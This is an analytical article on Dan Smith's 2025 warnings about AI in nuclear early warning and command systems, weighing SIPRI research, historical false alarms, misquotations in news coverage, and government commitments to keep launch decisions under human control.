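# Dan Smith on artificial intelligence, nuclear command and control, and strategic stability

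## Dan Smith, SIPRI and the record of Smith's remarks

Dan Smith is a British peace researcher who directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) from 2015 to 2025. In 2025, he warned repeatedly about artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. He wrote that AI could speed up decisions in a nuclear crisis and asked whether a human would still have time to doubt a false alarm. He also expected AI to be part of a new arms race and told interviewers that no machine should ever decide on a nuclear launch. News outlets in several countries repeated the warnings, not always in Smith's words.

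Smith has worked on peace and security for five decades. According to the Doha Forum's profile *Dan Smith*, he directed the International Peace Research Institute in Oslo from 1993 to 2001 and ran International Alert, a peacebuilding organisation in London, from 2003 to 2015. He is now a non-resident senior fellow at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva and a visiting professor at Nagasaki University. He lives in Stockholm, works as a consultant, writes a blog on international politics and helps to run dialogues between parties in conflict. The profile lists his current interests as mediation, ecological security, the crisis in world order, and regional security in the Middle East and Northeast Asia. AI is not among them, and Smith speaks about it as a generalist on war and peace who relies on specialists for the technology.

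Many of those specialists worked for him. SIPRI was founded in 1966 and studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. It uses open sources and has no access to state secrets. Its best-known publication is the SIPRI Yearbook, an annual survey with estimates of every country's nuclear warheads and military spending.

As SIPRI's director, Smith writes prefaces that recommend other people's work to the reader. He wrote one for *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, but Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) take sole responsibility for the report's views and information. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) carries a similar notice that the contributors' views are their own and not SIPRI's. The Yearbook introduction, which Smith signs, is closer to a personal essay in which he surveys the state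 of the world and argues a case, and its sources are more varied. *International stability, human security and the nuclear challenge* (Smith, 2025) cites SIPRI's own research on the risk from AI, *Popular Mechanics* on the threat that quantum sensors pose to submarines, and Vox and Wikipedia on the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Such an essay can be right and well informed, but it is a judgement and should not count as an extra finding on top of the research it cites.

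### The terms

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect intolerable retaliation. It works only if the victim can still retaliate after absorbing the first blow, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. Submarines are the standard example. As Smith explains the usual assumption, a nuclear-powered submarine has the whole ocean to hide in, so its missiles will always be available as a last resort, and because they are available, the situation that would require them never arises. Anything that makes submarines easier to find, or missiles easier to shoot down, weakens that assumption.

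Strategic stability has many definitions, and Boulanin and colleagues choose a narrow one. Relations between nuclear rivals are stable when nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability). Both require each side to be confident that the other cannot take away its ability to strike back, and a mistaken fear can do as much damage as a justified one. AI complicates this because it is mostly software, which nobody can count from a satellite.

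Early warning consists of the satellites, radars and software that detect a possible missile attack and report it up the chain of command. It feeds into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning, decide on nuclear use and send orders to the forces. In outline, a sensor registers something, software classifies it, an officer judges the report and passes it on or holds it back, leaders decide, and an order goes out. AI could enter at any of these steps. Helping to classify a radar signal is very different from controlling the order, though news reports often conflate the two.

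Both the Soviet Union and the United States adopted launch on warning, which allows retaliation after an attack is reported but before it lands, and therefore makes speed important. Boulanin and colleagues write that, as early as the 1960s, nuclear-armed states saw AI as a way to fully or partly automate early warning and command, so that commanders could identify a threat and a response more quickly.

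The new development in the 2010s was machine learning, which builds software by fitting it to data instead of writing each rule by hand. Such software can find patterns that no programmer could have specified, but it has serious weaknesses for a warning system. Contributors to Boulanin's volume describe it as brittle, meaning that it may fail badly when a task differs even slightly from those in its training. They also say that people struggle to explain its outputs and that an adversary could defeat it by feeding false signals to a sensor. There is no data from a real nuclear missile attack on which to train it. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues knew of no reliable method for testing and verifying the safety of such systems.

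### The prefaces and the Boulanin project

In May 2019 Smith signed the preface to the first volume from a SIPRI project on machine learning, autonomy and strategic stability. Most of the preface is about power. Smith points to the rise of China, Russia's return to a great-power role under Vladimir Putin, and American disenchantment with institutions that the United States did much to create. He writes that regional rivalries and strategic triangles are gradually replacing the old Russian–US contest, while the arms control framework from the end of the cold war disintegrates. He then lists AI with robotics, quantum technology, nanotechnology, biotechnology and digital fabrication. Smith leaves open how states will use these technologies but calls it "beyond dispute" that nuclear-armed states will seek to use them for their security. He mentions that many people think AI is potentially the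 most transformative of these, but does not say whether he agrees.

The preface to the final report, from June 2020, reuses much of this text. Smith now describes the China–US rivalry as increasingly replacing the Russian–US one as the main confrontation in world politics, and he adds the pandemic as a possible further source of trouble. He drops the remark about the most transformative technology. Neither preface mentions faster decisions, false alarms or human control over a launch, so they are poor evidence for the warnings that later made news.

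Smith relied on the project behind them in 2025. Vincent Boulanin, a SIPRI researcher, led it for two years with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation. Boulanin and colleagues found the existing literature small, Western-centric and rather abstract. They hypothesized that the effect of military AI would vary by region, depending on the size and sophistication of arsenals, the speed of adoption, the balance between the rivals and the maturity of their relationship. SIPRI therefore held workshops on Euro-Atlantic relations in Stockholm in May 2018, on East Asia in Beijing that September, and on South Asia in Colombo in February 2019. A further meeting in New York brought the regions together. At these meetings, AI experts joined scholars and practitioners of nuclear strategy and arms control. The participants and authors came from 19 countries and territories,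 including every nuclear-armed state except North Korea.

Three edited volumes came out of the workshops. Boulanin's has 14 contributors from Europe, Russia and the United States. Saalman (2019) edited the East Asian volume under the same title, and Topychkanov (2020) the South Asian one. The three editors then wrote the final report with two other SIPRI researchers, Fei Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson. The report includes case studies of the eight declared nuclear-armed states. It omits Israel because Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

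For the case studies, the team collected what governments had published, which varied widely in detail. The United States had released strategies, road maps and reports with concrete details of the capabilities it wanted. China and Russia also seemed to know what they wanted from AI, and both measured themselves against American plans. France and Britain had only begun to set out their plans, India and Pakistan had published less still, and there was little information on North Korea. Even the most forthcoming governments had disclosed little about AI inside their nuclear forces. The researchers could therefore establish that every nuclear-armed state had made AI a priority, but could not say in much detail how any of them was using it in early warning or NC3. They reasonably describe their conclusions about stability as "informed speculation".

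Boulanin and colleagues expected nuclear forces to adopt AI slowly and steadily, as armed forces usually adopt technology. They thought AI could either strengthen or weaken stability, and that it was too early to determine the net effect. If a dominant power uses AI to improve its nuclear forces, a weaker rival's deterrent loses some of its value and stability suffers. If the weaker side benefits, the gap may close and leave each side vulnerable to the other, which deterrence theory considers stable. Where two rivals are already well matched, AI might even help a little by giving leaders more confidence that they can manage a crisis. AI could also do harm before anyone deploys it, because a state that believes a rival's AI will one day threaten its second strike may raise its alert level or build more weapons.

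They accept that an AI system could fail, or that people could misuse one, in a way that turns a crisis into a nuclear war, but several destabilizing developments would have to coincide. They find it "hard to imagine" that AI alone could be the determining trigger, and think that tension between states, lack of communication and poor signalling of intentions would matter as much or more.

The judgement about triggers was explicitly about the geopolitical context of 2020. In the 2025 introduction Smith describes a much worse one, with great-power confrontation at an intensity not seen since the end of the cold war and the last US–Russian arms control treaty close to expiry. This change makes the other conditions on the list easier to meet, but it does not refute the claim about AI alone. The researchers themselves acknowledge that the forecast of slow adoption could be wrong, because some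 states may find the benefits irresistible and lower their safety standards to keep an edge.

The 2020 report is about narrow AI, software for a defined task such as recognising objects in images, and its authors thought general-purpose AI would remain science fiction for the foreseeable future. That view has dated badly. The report's list of abbreviations has no entry for large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind today's chatbots. SIPRI (2025), an October report on governance where AI and nuclear weapons meet, includes the abbreviation. The 2020 report's reasoning about deterrence still holds because it does not depend on the type of software, but its expectations about the pace and capability of AI need to be reassessed.

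### What Smith wrote and told interviewers in 2025

The introduction to SIPRI Yearbook 2025 contains the fullest statement on AI and nuclear weapons among these texts, in a passage of about a page. The rest of the chapter covers the new Trump administration, the state of arms control, the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and elsewhere, and climate change. AI comes up in the section on a new arms race, after quantum technology and a longer discussion of missile defence.

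Smith begins with the competition for an edge in AI, for both attack and defence, and grants that the technology has benefits. He then makes his central claim, that "the careless adoption of AI could significantly increase nuclear risk". His footnote cites the 2020 report by Boulanin and colleagues and Chernavskikh's SIPRI paper *Nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence* (2024). Both support the claim only with "careless" and "could" included, since Boulanin and colleagues declined to give a net effect. Smith does not pass on the more reassuring part of both sources, where SIPRI's researchers give reasons adoption may be slower. Chernavskikh, for example, expects AI to affect early warning and NC3 but adds that technological and logistical factors may limit or slow its adoption.

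Smith thinks the key point is that AI can handle huge amounts of data quickly. He says the new technologies could make it easier to monitor compliance with arms control agreements, but that they also speed up decisions in a crisis, which brings a risk of war through miscommunication, misunderstanding or a technical accident. He focuses on inadvertent war because he thinks there are no credible circumstances in which starting a nuclear war would be rational. The page ends with the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 distrusted a computer's report of an American attack, and with the question of whether anyone will have the time or the opportunity to do the same in future.

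In the same month, SIPRI (2025) published a study of a wider problem. According to the study, much of the danger comes from conventional military uses of AI, outside nuclear weapon systems, that could shorten the time for decisions or threaten second-strike forces.

Two interviews accompanied the Yearbook's release. Agence France-Presse (AFP) published the first on 15 June 2025 as *World faces new nuclear arms race, researchers warn*. In it, Smith predicts a "highly technological" race in outer space and cyberspace. AFP reports, without quoting him, that AI will probably complement humans at first. Smith told the agency that full automation would be the next step and "a step that must never be taken".

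The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) published the other a day later. In DW's *Risk of nuclear war grows amid new arms race* (2025), Smith describes a race as much about software as about hardware, draws a red line at letting AI decide on a launch, and asks who will play Petrov's part in a world of AI. In the same article, the reporter writes that a small glitch in a system totally reliant on language models and machine learning could lead to a nuclear strike. DW does not attribute that claim to Smith, though he may well agree with it.

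### Two doubtful quotations

SIPRI's press release for the launch of the Yearbook on 16 June, *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), quotes Smith as writing that the coming arms race "carries much more risk and uncertainty than the last one". DW repeated the phrase and placed it in the introduction. The corresponding passage in the published chapter is milder, saying that the risks "are likely to be more diverse and more serious" than in the last race. SIPRI's press staff may have worked from an earlier draft, but neither text shows whether they did.

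The two versions differ slightly in what they claim. In the press release, SIPRI makes a flat statement about the amount of risk, while in the chapter Smith makes a forecast, qualified by "likely", and half of it is about variety. The press release also strengthens the passage on crisis decisions. Smith writes that faster decisions bring "the risk of a war" by mistake, which SIPRI paraphrases as a higher risk of nuclear conflict. Five years earlier, SIPRI had similarly announced the Boulanin report under the headline *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, although the researchers had said it was too early to determine the net effect. The chapter is the better source for Smith's considered view.

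The second quotation has spread more widely. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, published *AI For Nuclear Launch Decision Is "True Doomsday Scenario"* (2025) on 18 June. The article reported that Smith had written in the Yearbook introduction of "approaching true doomsday scenarios" if the launch decision is fully handed over to AI. The chapter's section on the arms race, which contains the passage on AI, does not include such a sentence.

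The quotation almost certainly began as a remark to AFP. Smith told the agency that if our prospects of escaping nuclear war lay "in the hands of an artificial intelligence", we would be "close to the doomsday scenarios". Free Malaysia Today (2025) ran the AFP story with identical wording. NDTV's version has the same structure and striking noun, but different words in between.

A second quotation in the NDTV article was also altered. In it, Smith sees the warning signs of a new arms race at a dangerous and unstable moment "for geopolitics". In AFP's story, the warning signs and the dangerous moment appear in two separate quotations, and "for geopolitics" is the reporter's addition, outside the quotation marks. NDTV or an earlier source combined the two quotations and attributed the reporter's words to Smith. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald printed the genuine AFP line about full automation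 next to the reworded doomsday sentence, as if Smith had made both remarks. Translation out of English and back again could produce such changes, but that is a guess, and the person who first reworded the doomsday sentence remains unidentified.

The rewording also changed the meaning. NDTV's sentence refers only to the decision to launch, while Smith's remark to AFP was looser and broader. Our prospects of avoiding nuclear war could depend on a machine well before machines control the launch decision, for instance if leaders relied on software to determine whether an attack was under way.

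## Faster decisions and false alarms

Smith warns that quick data processing could lead to quick decisions, and then to missed errors and a war that nobody intended. His argument depends on faster decisions leaving less time to catch an error, a step he only implies through the Petrov story.

Smith focuses on accidents because he thinks starting a nuclear war is never rational. He argues that it would be self-destruction even for a state that faces defeat in a conventional war, and even if that state has better missile defences and a comprehensive technological lead. He sees the danger in a technical glitch that human error makes worse, at a time when the two sides are already hostile and suspicious.

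Some of his own researchers take deliberate use more seriously. In SIPRI's June 2025 study of military AI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer list several reasons why a state might use nuclear weapons first, such as believing that an attack is imminent or wanting to halt a conventional offensive. Smith's argument doesn't depend on deliberate use being unlikely, though. The possibility of deliberate nuclear war adds a danger without making accidents less likely. Besides, leaders who retaliate because of a false alarm may be acting rationally on the information they have.

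Smith's claim that faster software will make leaders rush is weaker. A missile takes the same time to arrive however fast the defender's computers run. If software cuts two minutes from the analysis, leaders should have two more minutes to think, which is why the superpowers automated the detection of threats. Smith's argument therefore needs something else to use up the time saved. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that the same technology might do this by quickening the pace of warfare, which leaves commanders less time and creates demand for still more automation.

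### The Petrov incident

Smith's example comes from a tense moment in the cold war, a few weeks after Soviet air defence had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into restricted airspace. At about half past midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning command centre around 100 kilometres south of Moscow. His screen showed data from Oko, a satellite system designed to detect the hot plumes of missiles. The system reported the launch of an intercontinental missile from the United States and then, according to DW, four more.

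Petrov's job was to interpret the warning and report it. He and his team checked their other intelligence but could not establish whether the alarm was false. He decided that it was, partly on instinct. He knew the system's technical limits, and an American attack with only five missiles made no sense to him, because it would do little damage and invite massive retaliation. He was right, as the satellite had detected sunlight on clouds rather than missiles. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, adds that Petrov was officially reprimanded for not following protocol. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors that the alarm was false or held the warning back.

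Smith comes close to the common account in which Petrov alone prevented nuclear war. He credits Petrov's distrust of the software with saving humanity from catastrophe, though he grants that nobody can know what Petrov's superiors would have done. Topychkanov, in a 2019 chapter on Russian nuclear forces, gives reasons to be more cautious about Petrov's role. Petrov had no say over retaliation, Oko was only one of several sources of warning, and it later emerged that the others did not support the alert. Topychkanov still considers the risk of a wrong order to have been high at the time. Soviet plans called for launch on warning, and in a real attack the operators would have had almost no time to double-check.

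Smith asks whether a future Petrov would have enough time, and whether such officers and their superiors will have a place in the process at all. Petrov could doubt the alarm because he saw that it reported five missiles and knew how unreliable the system was. If software had merged the satellite data with all the other data and shown him only the word "attack" and a high probability, he would have had the same amount of time but much less reason to doubt the alarm.

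### Two American false alarms

Boulanin and colleagues describe two American false alarms alongside Petrov's. On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet strike under way. While senior officers conferred to assess the threat, the missile force received a preliminary warning and the whole North American interceptor force went on alert. The officers then checked the raw satellite and radar data, found no sign of an attack and cancelled the alert. A simulation of a Soviet attack had somehow appeared on the live warning display.

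On 3 June 1980 the warning systems reported another Soviet strike, but the number of missiles kept changing. John Borrie, who wrote about cold war automation in the same volume as Topychkanov, describes how the military telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 2.26 a.m. to report 220 incoming missiles. A few minutes later they called back and said 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell Carter, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, when a third call told him it was a false alarm. A computer chip costing less than a dollar had failed and caused the alarm.

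In both cases the Americans caught the error by checking other data, with little reliance on instinct. Borrie explains that the United States used independent kinds of sensor so that operators could compare them. This was expensive, and the Soviet system did not always have it, so Petrov's common sense was in part a substitute for missing equipment. But extra equipment also makes a system more complex, which can cause other failures. People do not always use their judgement, either. Borrie notes that in 1980 American duty officers followed the full procedure even though it arguably should have been clear that something was wrong with the system.

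These incidents are good evidence that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and that a few minutes of checking can matter enormously. None of them involved machine learning, so they do not show whether newer software would fail more or less often.

### Why a better system can still mislead

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, and the warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm per 1,000 nights. Over 100,000 nights, or about 274 years, we would expect one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. An officer who sees an alarm should therefore think it has about a 1% chance of being real.

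A much better system might give only one false alarm per 100,000 nights. Over that period we would expect about one real alarm and one false one. Alarms would be far more believable than before, but about half would still be false, because real attacks are so rare that even a tiny rate of false alarms makes them as common as real ones.

As a side effect, officers with the new system would probably never see an alarm of any kind in their careers, so if one came, they would have no experience of the system being wrong. Officers with the old system would see a false alarm every three years or so and learn to doubt the system.

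The better system is still safer unless people react to it very differently. It gives a hundredth as many false alarms, so leaders would have to be 100 times as likely to act on each one before it caused as many mistaken launches. If they would have acted on 1 in 1,000 of the old false alarms, they would have to act on 1 in 10 of the new ones to make as many mistaken launches. That is a large change, but it is conceivable if the new system has a reputation for never being wrong.

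Fear also affects how leaders judge an alarm. Suppose that in a crisis they put the chance of an attack that night at 1 in 1,000. With the better system, they would calculate that an alarm was 99% likely to be real. If the true chance of an attack were still 1 in 100,000, the correct figure would be about 50%, and their near-certainty would come from fear, not the sensors. The background of hostility and suspicion that Smith describes therefore matters however good the software is.

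An independent check can help more than a better algorithm. Operators could combine two of the poorer systems, each with one false alarm per 1,000 nights, and raise the alarm only if both agree. If the systems' errors are unrelated, both will give a false alarm on the same night only once in a million nights, and an alarm will be real about 91% of the time. The chance of detecting an attack falls slightly, to about 98%.

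### SIPRI's accident scenarios

Machine learning makes it harder to know how often a system will be wrong. Boulanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes too small for the human eye to notice made recognition software mislabel an image. In another, software identified familiar objects with over 99% confidence in images that meant nothing to people. Those experiments date from 2014 and 2015, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. But a warning officer still cannot assume that the confidence software displays is the probability that an alarm is real.

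At SIPRI's workshops in Stockholm and New York, participants discussed a modern version of the Petrov incident, in which a machine-learning system wrongly reports an attack and commanders have minutes to respond. Some worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. They thought a system with better detection would seem safer, so operators would see less need to verify its reports.

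A Russian expert disagreed. "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time," he said, and states with weapons on alert have learned to require confirmation from several systems before they act. With machine learning, they would presumably combine systems that used different algorithms and training data. Other participants doubted that every state would take such care, and North Korea came up repeatedly. But North Korea, India and Pakistan reportedly had no early-warning systems or operationally deployed nuclear weapons at the time, so a Petrov incident there seemed unlikely outside a deep crisis or a war. The Russian expert's argument is more convincing for the two largest arsenals, provided that the systems really are independent.

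A harder objection to answer is that as warning software becomes more complex, operators may no longer understand what it is doing. If it then behaves oddly, they may be unable to tell a malfunction from a cyberattack or a deliberate attempt to fool the sensors, either of which would look like the start of a war. One expert concluded that the people who run early warning should not also authorize a launch.

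Operators can also cause deaths by trusting an automated system too little, so teaching them to distrust it would not solve the problem. Boulanin and colleagues cite Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American warship *USS Vincennes* shot down in 1988, as a case in which the ship's crew relied too little on an automated system. Humans were also in the loop in Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft because their operators could not regain a clear picture of events in time.

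Smith also mentions war through misunderstanding, and one workshop participant devised a scenario of this kind. Underwater sensors near Murmansk, a major Russian naval base, detect an unknown object. Russia suspects a submarine or an autonomous torpedo and puts its naval and air forces on high alert. The United States notices and does the same. The object is actually a surveillance drone that a non-nuclear American ally has lost control of without telling Washington. AI plays a modest part in the scenario, and a telephone call could end the crisis. Boulanin and colleagues call the scenario a remote possibility.

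### Hurried advice outside the nuclear system

In SIPRI's June 2025 study, Chernavskikh and Palayer focus on decision-support systems, software that sorts information or recommends options to a human who decides. Armed forces use such software in conventional operations, where it attracts less scrutiny than it would in NC3. If it speeds up the fighting, leaders may face a nuclear decision sooner and with less time to prepare. Smith's argument lacks this step, which explains how leaders could have less time even if their early-warning systems became faster.

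The study also describes how software might bias leaders towards acting. A system could do so by recommending an attack, but Chernavskikh and Palayer think that layout and wording could push a reader towards a more aggressive conclusion even when the software recommends nothing. They distinguish predictions that rest on physics, such as where a missile will land, from guesses about what an opponent intends. A leader who has seen software make excellent physical predictions may trust it too readily to judge intentions, which it may do poorly. Software may also shape the assessments behind a decision before anyone asks for that decision.

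Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. If an opponent used AI to mount a cyberattack on such a system during a conventional war, the victim might respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

The two researchers consider the danger greatest for Russia and the United States, which keep weapons ready to launch within minutes. France has no launch-on-warning policy, and China and India typically store their warheads apart from the launchers in peacetime, so a mistaken launch would take longer, leaving more time to discover the error. China may be losing some of that extra time. DW, reporting on the 2025 Yearbook, noted that China may now keep some warheads on missiles.

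These claims are plausible, but they are inferences from known weaknesses of software and people. Chernavskikh and Palayer say AI "may compress" the time for decisions, but they do not measure by how much.

### Could AI give leaders more time?

Messmer sets out the opposing case, that AI in early warning could give leaders longer to decide and to calm a crisis, because software can recognize patterns faster than a person and analyse more of the data. Boulanin and colleagues list the same benefit among the ways AI might strengthen stability. A chapter on American forces, in the same volume as Topychkanov's, adds that machine learning could reduce false alarms by helping radars tell missiles from aircraft and birds. The evidence for that is thin, since the chapter's source on better radar discrimination is an ornithology study.

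Early warning already uses a simpler kind of AI. Missile-warning systems follow rules written by programmers and pass their results to human operators for validation, as Chernavskikh explains in his earlier paper for SIPRI (2024). Such software is predictable but works badly in situations its rules do not cover. Governments therefore have to choose between software they can understand and software that may detect more but is harder to check. Some experts expect them to keep rule-based software for nuclear uses because the consequences of failure are so severe.

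Whether AI makes a mistaken launch more likely in a particular country depends largely on how commanders use the time it saves. The risk falls if they keep the old deadline and use the extra time to examine raw data. It rises, as Smith argues, if they bring the deadline forward because a rival has become faster. Governments could learn a good deal from exercises that give crews false alarms with and without the new software and record how long the crews take and how often they believe the alarm. SIPRI bases its conclusions on history, workshops and argument, and results from such exercises would be better evidence than any of these.

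The rate of false alarms would be harder to establish. A government could run new software alongside the old in peacetime and count its alarms, but confirming a rate of one per 100,000 nights would take centuries. Peacetime results are also a poor guide to a crisis, when the opponent is moving forces and may be trying to deceive the sensors. Messmer considers this gap between peacetime and crisis data a key challenge. AI models have become much more capable since she wrote in 2025 and may cope better with unfamiliar situations, but nobody can test them on a real nuclear attack.

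Cross-checking is the most promising safeguard, and Boulanin and colleagues recommend using different types of sensor, algorithms trained on different data, and human analysts who can tell when the results look wrong. The lack of real attacks is a problem here too, because designers would have to train their systems largely on simulations, and two systems trained on similar simulations might make the same mistake at the same time. The 91% in the illustration would then be far too high, and the officers on duty would have no way of knowing.

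Leaders could also gain time without AI. Boulanin and colleagues point out that if Russia and the United States took their missiles off launch-on-warning alert, decision makers would have longer to assess an alarm from any system. The researchers considered this step unrealistic in 2020.

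## Keeping the launch decision human

In the June 2025 interview with DW, Smith called for a red line: "the decision on nuclear launch cannot be made by artificial intelligence". He thought probably all political and military leaders would agree. He did not say what counts as making the decision, which depends on what the machine is used for.

At one extreme, a machine could detect an attack, judge it to be real and send the launch order without any person taking part. Smith's line clearly forbids this. On any sensible reading, it also forbids leaders from giving a machine authority in advance, by switching it on during a crisis and setting the conditions under which it should launch. Leaders might say that a human had made the decision and the machine merely carried it out, but the machine would be judging whether those conditions hold, which is the hardest part of the decision.

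A rule that humans must make the launch decision still permits software that recommends a launch to a leader who can refuse, and software that only supplies the warning. Governments are much more likely to adopt these than software that can launch on its own, and in Smith's example, the Petrov incident, the warning system failed. The rule also doesn't cover weapons that steer themselves after a human has launched them. Russia is reportedly developing one, a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon.

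### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union came close to crossing Smith's line in the 1980s, when it built Perimetr, often called the Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. In the usual account, the high command would switch the system on in a crisis. If Perimetr then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and could not reach the General Staff, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners also considered a version without the crew.

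The crew keeps Perimetr barely on the permitted side of Smith's line. Without them, it would have been a machine with authority given in advance. People switch it on and fire the rockets, but they rely on the machine to detect that the country is under attack and their superiors are gone, and a crew cut off underground would have few ways to check.

The wording also leaves a gap, because a system like Perimetr needs only sensors and fixed rules, not machine learning. A government could build a fully automatic version and truthfully say that it involved no artificial intelligence. Smith draws the line because somebody must be able to doubt the alarm, and since that reason applies to any machine, "no machine may decide" would be a better rule.

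A serious argument for such systems is that leaders who are sure retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. Perimetr was designed to wait for actual explosions, so sunlight on clouds should not trigger it. A partly automatic system could therefore be less likely to start a war over a false alarm than a human who has ten minutes to decide under launch on warning. But if the system goes wrong, the people who could have corrected it may be dead or out of contact. Submarines that can survive a first strike offer leaders much of the same reassurance without that risk.

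### A leader with minutes to decide

Suppose a president has six minutes to decide, a screen showing one strike recommended by software, and a button to approve it. This arrangement satisfies Smith's line because a human decides, but the president may not have a real choice. To refuse sensibly, the president would need time to ask questions, some evidence that had not passed through the same software, and at least one other option. Without these, the president's approval adds little to the software's recommendation, especially since people tend to trust automated advice.

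Leaders may have less than six minutes to decide. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report from October 2025, describes how India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan during the fighting in May of that year. One strike targeted an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The SIPRI researchers think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI. With so little time, a person overseeing the system could do no more than accept the software's answer.

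Governments have discussed what real human control requires, but mostly for conventional weapons. According to a 2024 UN report, which Su and colleagues summarize, operators of autonomous weapons should be able to exercise judgement, limit the targets and duration of an attack, change the mission, and interrupt or switch off the system. Being able to interrupt or switch off the system helps less with nuclear weapons because nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so humans have to exercise control before the launch.

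### What governments have promised

Smith's claim about agreement roughly matches what leaders say. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This promise is broader than Smith's line, because "informing" a decision could include warning and advice, but the three governments did not specify which actions are critical.

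In November 2024 President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping stressed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a position very close to Smith's. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan say in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a SIPRI paper from March 2025, that it remains to be seen how the two countries will put this into practice, especially under President Trump.

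The wording from the 2022 paper reappeared in the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries, including Pakistan, endorsed this non-binding document. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

Even friendly governments have been wary of promising human control. In February 2023 the United States included the same promise in a draft declaration on military AI, then removed it before the international launch that November. American officials said consultations with allies had shown that much more discussion was needed. According to the October report, some officials from countries without nuclear weapons feared that the promise would seem to legitimize a human decision to use nuclear weapons.

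Russia has made no comparable commitment, and was reportedly reluctant to negotiate one with the other four nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT. In December 2024 the commander of its missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, called replacing a human in the decision "currently impractical", because Russia had not yet fully studied the technology. That is reassuring for now, but his objection is technical, and better engineering could remove it. India, Israel and North Korea have taken no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons.

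| State | Statement supporting human control | Vote on the 2025 UN resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 paper, Biden–Xi, REAIM | Against |
| United Kingdom | 2022 paper, REAIM | Against |
| France | 2022 paper, REAIM | Against |
| China | Biden–Xi | Abstained |
| Pakistan | REAIM | Did not vote against |
| India | No clear official position | Did not vote against |
| Russia | No clear official position | Against |
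| Israel | No clear official position | Against |
| North Korea | No clear official position | Against |

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the dangers of building AI into NC3 systems. The Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that AI will not start a decision on nuclear use by itself.

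The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. An earlier committee vote on the text was 115 to 8, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore pointed out in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour.

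France, Britain and the United States voted against a demand that resembles their own promise. This is weak evidence that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons. The resolution opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. It also covers whole command systems, while the three governments had promised human control only over critical actions. Either could have led them to vote no. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, which have no nuclear weapons, also voted against it. But the vote does show that governments will make a promise in their own paper that they won't accept as a demand from other countries.

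The next attempt, at the 2026 NPT review conference, also failed. The first draft of the final document mentioned human control over nuclear weapons, but the reference was gone by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). InDepthNews, a less authoritative source, reported that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. The conference adopted no final document in any case, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme.

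Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have therefore endorsed something like Smith's position, though none of their statements is legally binding. "Probably all" leaders may well be true of their private opinions, but it overstates what they have been willing to sign.

### SIPRI's case for a wider limit

SIPRI's researchers started from a position close to Smith's. The 2019 volume that Boulanin edited listed a binding agreement on human control as one option for reducing the risk. By 2025 their successors thought that a promise to keep a "human in the loop" for the final decision covered too little.

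In the March paper, Su and colleagues explain that the phrase is popular because it addresses accidental nuclear use without requiring governments to change their forces or strategies, so nuclear-armed states can accept it. They propose extending the general promise to every nuclear-armed state, then adding technical red lines for particular systems. They also want limits on AI's role in the wider setting in which leaders decide. A single rule for every system would not work, because principles written for command systems may not suit early warning or the vehicles that deliver the weapons.

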